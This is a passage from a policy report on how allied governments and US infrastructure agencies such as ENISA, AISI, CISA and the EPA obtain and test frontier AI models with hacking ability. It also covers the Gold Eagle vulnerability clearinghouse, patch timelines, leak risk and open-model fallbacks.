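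On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). That was 156 days after Anthropic's April announcement and about 100 days after its offer. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1.

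The Next Web contrasts this wait with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ENISA had within about a week of its release. The comparison slightly favours OpenAI, because Astra was already out, whereas Anthropic has never put Mythos 5 on general sale. Both companies gave access by agreement, so neither case shows that the AI Act's new powers worked. The August deadline may have encouraged Anthropic, but the Commission has not said so.

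Less is known about access for the ECB and Germany's cyber agency, the BSI. Bloomberg described ENISA as the first EU agency to get Mythos, so the ECB evidently did not have it at the start of June, despite having demanded it. The Free Press Journal's list includes Germany but does not name the organisations, so it does not show whether the BSI was one of them.

The Commission and ENISA are working on a plan for regular access to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, which could spare them from renegotiating the technical arrangements for each new model.

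### How Britain lost early access and got it back

Britain's AISI had a head start because it had worked with the American developers for years. But its access depended on goodwill, and in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report of 24 September summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June, so either US officials had applied the policy less strictly then, or they had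 reviewed the model before AISI did.

The request explains Anthropic's refusal to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 better than the accident during AISI's own tests that summer does. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the request prompted the refusal. ENISA did not get the model either, though it had no part in the accident. Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

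The White House reversed course within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI models before release, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The decision allowed companies to share models but did not require them to, and it may still let American testers go first. It is unclear from AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra whether early testing has resumed.

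### Testing a model, using it and hearing about it

In news reports, "access" can mean that a government tests a model, that it is briefed on the model, or that a national company uses the model for defence. A government learns far more from testing than from a briefing. If a company uses the model, the government learns only what the company passes on.

| | Testing by a public body | Defensive use by national organisations | Summaries for officials |
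|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI tested Mythos Preview by 14 April; it did not get Mythos 5.1 | Nine public organisations searched their code with frontier models | AISI can report its own results to ministers |
| Japan | None known | GPT-5.5-Cyber for some financial institutions from 29 May; Mythos for the three largest banks by 11 June | Bessent described the leading models on 12 May; the two governments planned to share more |
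| India | None known | Fewer than ten organisations, some in government, from June | Talks with Anthropic and Washington from April |
| EU | ENISA had GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 by 10 September | ENISA may use Mythos 5 for defence | Commission meetings with Anthropic in May |
| ECB | Had not received Mythos by 1 June | Had not received Mythos by 1 June | Not public |
| Germany | Not public for the BSI | Unnamed organisations reportedly joined Glasswing in June | Not public |

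Japan's banks were using advanced models three months before ENISA got Mythos 5, but the EU now has a public agency running its own tests, which Japan is not known to have. Japan's arrangement was better for patching a bank's software quickly. A government deciding whether to warn every hospital in the country needs a public agency that runs its own tests, as Britain and the EU have.

### Whether an ally can be a trusted partner

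The US executive order sets no criteria for the trusted partners that get early access to a model. The framework is unpublished, and according to Axios it is unclear whether foreign governments can qualify under it. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that even American companies were confused about who was eligible.

Nothing published rules allies out of the status under the order, but no ally is publicly known to hold it. Some allies do have access to restricted models. Techzine reports that NATO, like ENISA, is in Glasswing. But Glasswing is Anthropic's programme and began before the order, and membership may not extend to the next model, as ENISA found with Mythos 5.1.

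The US argument for getting access first has some merit, because a new model may reveal flaws in US military or government systems, and each additional recipient could leak the model or what it finds. A short delay for allies would therefore be reasonable. The delay is harder to justify when nobody outside the US government knows how long it will last, since attackers will not wait for banks in allied countries to strengthen their defences.

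### Bargaining for access

In May, the Takshashila Institution proposed a bargaining strategy for India. In *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, Goswami, Das and Sharma (2026) argue that American companies have their own reasons to want India to have Mythos early. They point to the more than 2,100 "global capability centres" in India, offices where foreign companies do technical and support work, many of which belong to Glasswing partners. An attack that cut the power in Bengaluru would stop work at these centres and hurt clients in other countries.

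India's appeal to shared interests is fair, but it is not a strong threat. Microsoft can protect its Indian offices by using Mythos on its own code in the United States and sending out patches, without giving the Indian government the model. India has a better argument for software that Indians write, such as Finacle, because no American partner is responsible for fixing it and an unpatched flaw would also hurt banks in other countries.

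Goswami and colleagues also want India's technology agreements with the United States, Britain, Australia and the EU to include sharing information on AI's hacking abilities. Members of the Quad, which links India with the United States, Japan and Australia, would tell each other about software flaws that AI tools discover. Washington might accept this more easily than sharing a model, because a report of one flaw reveals much less. But India would still depend on its partners to look for flaws in the software it cares about.

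The brief recommends a small domestic task force under the National Cyber Security Coordinator. It would follow new models and prepare response plans for operators of critical infrastructure, with help from outside researchers because the government has too few AI experts. The task force would only make recommendations, which would keep it small but allow operators to ignore it.

### Guarantees between governments

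Woodward and Rogoyski think governments should negotiate continued access to models much as they negotiate supplies of energy or weapons. Dependent countries, alone or in groups, would ask for published criteria for restricting a model, consultation before one is restricted, exemptions for allies, and a remedy if access stops. They also want developers to keep serving allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders when they have to cut off everyone else.

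In June 2026, an exemption would probably have helped more than a promise of consultation. US officials acted about a day after hearing of the weakness in Fable 5, which left almost no time to consult anybody. Two weeks later they restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations. If the two governments had agreed a similar list of allied defenders in advance, those users could have kept working throughout.

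Allies may still want AI models of their own, as Europe did with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that promises about AI may be even less credible, because private companies own the models and also answer to shareholders and creditors.

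They also consider the objection that June was an aberration, and reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. What happened to AISI a month after their paper appeared in August supports that reply. The October reversal supports their conclusion that Britain's remaining weakness is more diplomatic than technical, because it took a minister's lobbying, rather than more British computing power, to get the access back.

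### The cost of building a substitute

For most countries, matching the leading American models is not a realistic alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a country that could keep up this year for $100 million would need about $1.2 billion two years later. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. It draws 130 to 180 megawatts, compared with about five for Isambard-AI in Bristol, the main source of Britain's public AI computing.

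A more affordable plan is to run an open model developed by someone else on domestic computers. The paper estimates that this would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus tens of millions a year for staff who can test and operate such models. It recommends that organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, with an open model as a fallback. For security work, organisations should regularly practise switching to the fallback so that they learn, before a real cut-off, what stops working.

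The government or operator should store the weights itself, because access through a hosting company can disappear as easily as access to Mythos did. It also needs machines that can run the model. The developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model with 2.8 trillion weights, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. A small country's cyber agency may not own that many, which is one reason the paper suggests sharing facilities across a region.

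Access to open models also depends on political decisions. In July the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies replied in a joint statement that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. China could also restrict its next generation of models to domestic use. A government with a stored copy of a model could keep using it after either decision, but the copy would slowly become outdated.

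### Leaks and weaker models

Goswami and colleagues suggest that India pay its open-source community to build AI security tools, perhaps with the EU. They acknowledge that attackers can use a capable open model without its safeguards. That risk justifies caution before publishing a new and more dangerous model, but it is a poor reason not to store Kimi K3, which criminals can already download.

With a closed model, the main risk is theft of the weights. Most of the arrangements allies sought would leave the weights with the developer, but India wanted local hosting, which could require another copy abroad. Keeping models in America does not make them safe, however. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

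Open models are also less capable than closed ones. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing, which is above the 24% scored by the best earlier open model but well below the closed models' scores. A defender relying on Kimi K3 could judge a flaw harmless when a better model could exploit it.

Much defensive work does not require that skill. Woodward and Rogoyski give the examples of sorting through system logs, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code, and the British exercise in scanning public code suggested the same. A tested fallback could therefore keep most of a bank's security work going during a cut-off. But officials could not use it to learn what the newest closed model can do to that bank. For that, they would still need a developer, and probably the US government, to let them test the model itself.

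## How critical-infrastructure agencies could test models before release

In April 2026 CISA, the US agency that helps power companies, water utilities and hospitals defend their networks, did not have access to Claude Mythos Preview, although the NSA and CAISI did. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's abilities but had not given it the model, so it was in much the same position as the foreign governments asking for access. When CISA got access in June, it was short of staff and had no clear instructions for using the model.

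### CISA's access, staff and budget

CISA received full access to Mythos Preview about nine weeks after its announcement, according to two unnamed people cited in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. At about the same time, Anthropic released its successor, Mythos 5, to selected users. Japan's three largest banks appear to have had Mythos by then, so CISA had little or no head start on foreign companies.

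A US official told Defense One that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had not set clear parameters for how CISA should use the model. Technology leaders at federal agencies had also complained privately that the office had not properly explained how to use it to scan for flaws. CISA's staff could perhaps have chosen their own targets, starting with software that many utilities share. But an industry source had told Axios in May that the staff no longer seemed to have the authority to work with companies and other agencies as they once did. Another source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game" in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

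By mid-2025 the agency had lost nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, according to a letter from House Democrats that Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026) published. Its chief AI officer left in 2025, and it had not replaced her by May 2026. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was also leaving.

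President Trump's 2027 budget proposal would shrink CISA further, though the figures conflict. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the proposal's summary lists a cut of $707 million, but its appendix shows only about $360 million. Axios put the number of jobs at risk at up to 766, and the House letter put it at nearly 900.

Other officials want to rebuild CISA. In June Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, gave Congress a target of about 2,800 staff, up from roughly 2,200 (Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure*). He had been suggesting 600 extra people, and the White House budget director was open to the idea, according to CyberScoop's *Trump budget boss Russell Vought open to re-staffing CISA* (2026). However, Mullin expected the rebuilding to take a year or more after the Senate confirmed a director,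 and CISA still had an acting director in August.

The losses matter most to small operators, which are least able to manage alone. According to a letter in *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (Sen. Warner's office, 2026), five of CISA's ten regional directors were in acting roles in June. The Department of Homeland Security had also stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which sends warnings to state and local governments. Restoring the old headcount might not be enough, since some experts doubted that CISA protected infrastructure well even before the cuts.

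### Help for small operators under section 2

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance on several subjects, including helping state and local authorities and infrastructure operators obtain cyber security tools. The Federal Register text lists "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" as examples of such operators. Where appropriate, the tools can include covered frontier models, which the NSA's director designates for their hacking ability.

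CISA had to plan access to a group of models that nobody had yet defined. Its guidance was due by 2 July, but the benchmark for deciding which models were covered was not due until 1 August.

A bigger problem is that section 2 provides no money. It directs the White House budget office to look for existing grants, but only for applicants developing AI tools that detect flaws. A rural hospital with two technicians would probably benefit more from a third technician to install patches. In April Tatyana Bolton, who runs a coalition of infrastructure operators and security companies, told Axios that the national cyber director's office should help operators that lack the resources to defend themselves.

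After the order, CISA issued a binding directive that encourages civilian federal agencies to fix flaws based on their risk and how easily attackers can exploit them. Such directives generally do not apply to private companies, according to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). A water utility may follow the same approach, but CISA can't require it to.

### How the clearinghouse became Gold Eagle

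Section 2 also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. It was meant to coordinate scanning to avoid duplicate work, confirm which flaws were real, and help get patches to those who needed them. The White House announced it on 14 July, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury hosts it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

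The Treasury was an odd choice to lead work that covers water and hospitals as well as banks. One reason for the choice was that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Critics quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the job belonged to CISA. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security said the work depends on trust between researchers and software makers, and that the Treasury lacks both the relationships and the mission for it.

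Officials have published few details of how Gold Eagle works. From descriptions by CISA and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a reported flaw appears to go through these steps:

1. A company or researcher submits a report through VINCE, an online platform that the institute runs. For an ordinary report, the reporter receives a reference number by email and the case waits as "pending", as CERT Coordination Center's *Case Handling* explains.
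2. Software checks the report, looks for duplicates and estimates how urgent the flaw is.
3. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center decide whether to take the case. They may question the reporter first.
4. The analysts work with the software's maker, which writes a patch.
5. Gold Eagle sends confirmed information to software makers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies, with advice on what to fix first.

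The third step is the most likely to cause delay. Moussouris warned that the coordination centre cannot afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months before anyone reads them. AI can fill such a queue quickly. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes a system built by the security company Mandiant that found more than 100 real, critical flaws in two days.

CISA planned to launch its own successor to VINCE on 17 September and to require it for all reports to the agency after 17 November, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. If CISA's own staff then handle more of the cases, the delay could move to CISA, which has also lost many of its people.

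SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a way to coordinate. The initiative can't order a company to fix anything. The article also notes that officials had not said which agency would run it day to day or how they would protect sensitive data.

Companies also have reasons to withhold their findings. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting flaws to Gold Eagle. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some protection from liability, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Operators most need early warning of flaws that have no fix yet. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to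 Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said companies may be especially reluctant to report such flaws.

The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking flaws. But officials don't seem to have published how many flaws it has received, how many patches it has sped up or how many utilities it has warned. Moussouris advised the government to record a baseline at the start so that people could tell whether the programme had helped. She still thought Gold Eagle could be valuable if it removed false and duplicate reports before they reached software makers. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, expected the shared information to be particularly useful to small operators.

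### What a general benchmark misses

Gold Eagle deals with flaws in software and does not test AI models. An agency responsible for water, power or hospitals would still need to find out what a new model can do to the systems in its sector.

The most obvious way for a sector agency to test a model is against the equipment that operators use. In a waterworks, programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that can stay in use for decades, typically control the pumps and valves. The agency could buy the most common controllers and connect them to the remote-access and office software that utilities use. Testers could then see whether a model that starts on a billing department computer can reach the pumps. They should install the old versions that utilities still run, because a model that fails against a product's latest version may easily break into one from ten years ago.

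Such a replica could not represent every utility, but it would be closer to a real waterworks than a general cyber range is, and the agency could reuse it for each new model.

In October the company Scale published a chemistry benchmark, developed through a partnership with CAISI, to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in that field (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). A water or hospital agency could similarly work with CAISI on a test for its own field.

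A sector agency could also compare a model's speed with that of its operators. Testers would give the model a newly published patch and time how long it takes to build an exploit, while the agency would ask utilities how long they take to install the patch. A utility is exposed for roughly

days exposed = days to install the patch − days to build the exploit

Suppose utilities take 40 days to install a patch and attackers need 10 days to build an exploit, leaving the utilities exposed for 30 days. If a new model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 39 days. If utilities then halve their installation time to 20 days, the exposure falls to 19 days. Faster patching would more than make up for the attackers' gain. An agency could not learn this from the model's score alone.

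The agency should test the model's value for defence separately, with the people who would use it. Testers could give it to a small utility's technicians and count how many real flaws they fixed in a week. A list of 400 possible flaws could leave the technicians worse off if they had no time to check it. The agency should also test whether the model's advice is safe, because a filter it recommends to block an attack on a pump controller might also block the operator's own commands.

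Both the public and restricted versions of a model matter in these tests. Most hospitals will only have the public version, and its safeguards may block legitimate defensive work, as users of Fable 5 complained. Testing it with the safeguards on would show how much the model would help a hospital.

### Four ways to arrange the tests

The quickest option is to include sector agencies in the government's existing tests. Specialists from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees drinking water, could join the NSA's and CAISI's testers and add a few tasks of their own. CAISI's agreements already let staff from other agencies take part. Few additional people would need access, and the cost would be small.

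But a seat does not guarantee influence, as CISA found in the spring. The cyber benchmark and its threshold are classified, as The Next Web reported, so a water engineer would probably need a security clearance to see how the NSA reached its verdict. The NSA has a key role in the programme, according to Nextgov, and it also wants the models for its own work, so its priorities may differ from a water regulator's.

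A shared secure laboratory would give sector agencies more control and could keep working replicas of a waterworks, a hospital network and a small bank ready for testing each new model. One possible host is a federally funded research and development centre, an organisation that works for the government over the long term but is not an ordinary government office. The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy non-profit, proposes such a centre for the Commerce Department in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. It argues that the centre could compete with industry for staff while remaining independent of commercial interests. The same structure would suit infrastructure testing, although the federation did not design it for that purpose. A new laboratory would probably take a year or more to set up and cost more than the other options.

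Accredited outside assessors could start with existing staff and buildings. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI currently depend on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors that companies choose. It proposes a body to accredit assessors and fund them independently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. But the institute also warns that a proposal for compulsory CAISI tests with a deadline would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff to finish on time.

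In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise in which the Defense Department would choose existing federally funded research centres to assess models. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for government use.

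The federation is trying to fix a weakness in the order, which lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. An outside assessor could catch mistakes. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so assessors working under that department's contracts would be less independent of the NSA than of OpenAI. A centre that answers to a civilian department would be a better check on the NSA.

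Under the same proposal, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, with advice from the NSA and CISA. That could help a small company whose control software runs hundreds of rural waterworks. The current arrangements are unpublished, so such a company may not know how to apply, and a developer choosing partners may never have heard of it.

The remaining option is to give operators early access and let them test their own systems. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) recommends a similar approach led by AI companies, with Project Glasswing as its example. The group argues that a government clearinghouse encourages groupthink and gives the state more access to companies' algorithms and weights. Glasswing's partners found thousands of serious flaws, which shows that the approach works for companies with strong security teams.

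Giving operators early access to a model works much less well for a small utility with nobody to run it. Operators also have no duty to share what they find, and a regulator could not judge how dangerous the model is from a hundred separate scans. Giving early access to the companies that supply utilities would solve some of these problems, because one supplier can fix a product that hundreds of utilities use.

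| Design | Speed | Expertise | Security | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats in central testing | Weeks, if staff have clearances | Strong on hacking, limited on equipment | Few extra users | Weak, because the NSA controls the standard | Low |
| Shared secure laboratory | Slow to build, then fast | Strong on both | Few users, but many secrets in one place | Good, if a civilian department funds it | High |
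| Accredited outside assessors | Months, or less at existing centres | Varies with the assessor | Depends on its buildings and staff | Good with public funding, weaker if developers pay | Medium |
| Early access for operators | Fast at well-staffed companies | Best on their own systems | Many extra users | Little independent judgment of the model | Low for government, high for operators |

The government should start with seats, because they require little more than a decision and some clearances. Meanwhile, it could pay an existing research centre to build the replicas, which takes time but does not require an unreleased model. Suppliers and well-staffed operators could get access after the government's tests, when officials know more about the risks. This combination would cost less than a new laboratory and give water and hospital specialists replicas to test on.

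### A 30-day test for water utilities

Section 3 of the order gives the government up to 30 calendar days with a covered model before other partners receive it. The EPA, for example, might test one with a research centre that already has a replica waterworks. If the model found 100 possible flaws and each took an engineer half a day to check, five engineers would need ten working days, or two weeks, to check them all.

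| Days | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Open accounts on the developer's servers, connect the replica and check that logging works |
| 4–6 | Run the model on known flaws to make sure the setup draws out its ability |
| 7–12 | Let the model attack the replica and search the software that utilities use |
| 10–23 | Check the 100 possible flaws by hand |
| 11–24 | Report each confirmed flaw to the product's maker |
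| 25–27 | Repeat the most important tests on the latest version of the model |
| 28–30 | Warn operators and recommend temporary protection |

The three days for setup are realistic only if the replica, contracts and security clearances are ready beforehand. If the EPA had to start clearing its staff on the first day, it might not finish before the model went to partners. The manual checks could also overrun. With 200 possible flaws, the same five engineers would need four weeks and finish on day 37.

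The agency should report flaws directly to the makers and copy the reports to Gold Eagle. If the reports had to wait three weeks for an analyst at the clearinghouse, some makers would hear about the flaws only after the 30 days had ended.

Even if every step in the table went to plan, few water utilities would have patches by day 30. Suppose a maker hears about a flaw on day 24 and takes 30 days to write and test a patch, releasing it on day 54. If a utility updates its control systems every 90 days and the patch comes out at a random point in that cycle, the utility would install it 45 days later on average, on day 99. If partners get the model on day 30 and the public on day 60, the average utility would still be exposed for 39 days after public release.

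| Event | With quarterly maintenance | With an urgent three-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Maker hears about the flaw | Day 24 | Day 24 |
| Maker publishes the patch | Day 54 | Day 54 |
| Developer releases the model to the public | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Utility installs the patch | Day 99 on average | Day 57 |

Installation overruns the most. Publishing the patch sooner would help, but even if the maker released it after seven days, a utility with quarterly maintenance would install it on about day 76, which is 16 days too late.

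The quarterly cycle is an assumption, because there seem to be no published figures on how quickly American water utilities patch. Speeds can vary widely elsewhere. On 27 October DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*, reported that CISA had given federal agencies until 29 October to deal with flaws that attackers were already exploiting on web servers. By contrast, Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of critical flaws in 2025. Patches may also come too late to prevent the first attacks. In March Mandiant estimated that exploits came an average of seven days before patches.

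A three-day deadline would be dangerous for many waterworks. A web server can restart in minutes, but a faulty update to a pump controller could interrupt the water supply. Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that patching this kind of equipment is not as simple as running a software update.

The warning on day 28 is therefore the most useful thing the agency could produce within the 30 days. The agency could use it to tell utilities to switch off remote access to certain controllers, change shared passwords and practise running the pumps by hand. They could do much of this in a few days, without waiting for a patch. The agency would have to word the warning carefully, because naming the vulnerable product and describing the flaw would also help attackers.

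### The risk of leaks

Developers and security officials can object that giving each extra agency access makes a leak more likely. The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April, reportedly through a vendor's systems, supports this objection. The group involved apparently did no hacking with the model, but criminals could have got in the same way.

The agencies that would take part have had security failures. CISA left keys to its cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months, according to Luta Security. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) reported on 1 December that bank regulators had defended their security to Congress after a breach of a system at the Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle.

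How much an extra agency adds to the risk of a leak depends on how many organisations already have the model. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak among n organisations is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Organisations with access | Chance of a leak | Chance after adding five agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 3, during the government's review | 3.0% | 7.7% |
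| 200, after a release to partners | 86.6% | 87.3% |

Once a developer has shared a model with about 200 organisations, as Anthropic had agreed to do by June, it is hard to argue that five more agencies add much risk. The objection is much stronger during the government's review, when adding them would more than double a small risk. This is another reason to begin by giving sector specialists a few places in the central tests, where they can use accounts that the government already protects.

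The type of access also matters. Charnock and colleagues recommend remedies such as temporary, monitored accounts on the developer's servers, which would let agencies test a model without holding its weights. These remedies might not have kept the April group out, but they could have limited how long it used the model. Agencies should apply the same rules to their contractors, so that unauthorised users do not get in through a vendor again.

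The test results may need even more protection than the model, because a developer can cut off a stolen account but nobody can take back a stolen list of unpatched flaws in water controllers. Moussouris made a similar point about Gold Eagle, calling a central store of such flaws "a juicy target for adversaries". A sector agency could store the names of affected utilities separately from the technical details, and delete the details once most utilities have installed the patch.

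Keeping sector agencies out of testing is also risky, because the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in July. On the timetable above, a typical utility would need more than three months from the start of testing to install a patch, so a four-month gap would leave little time to spare. If the EPA learned of the danger only when partners or the public did, many waterworks would probably still have the flaw when criminals could download a model able to exploit it.
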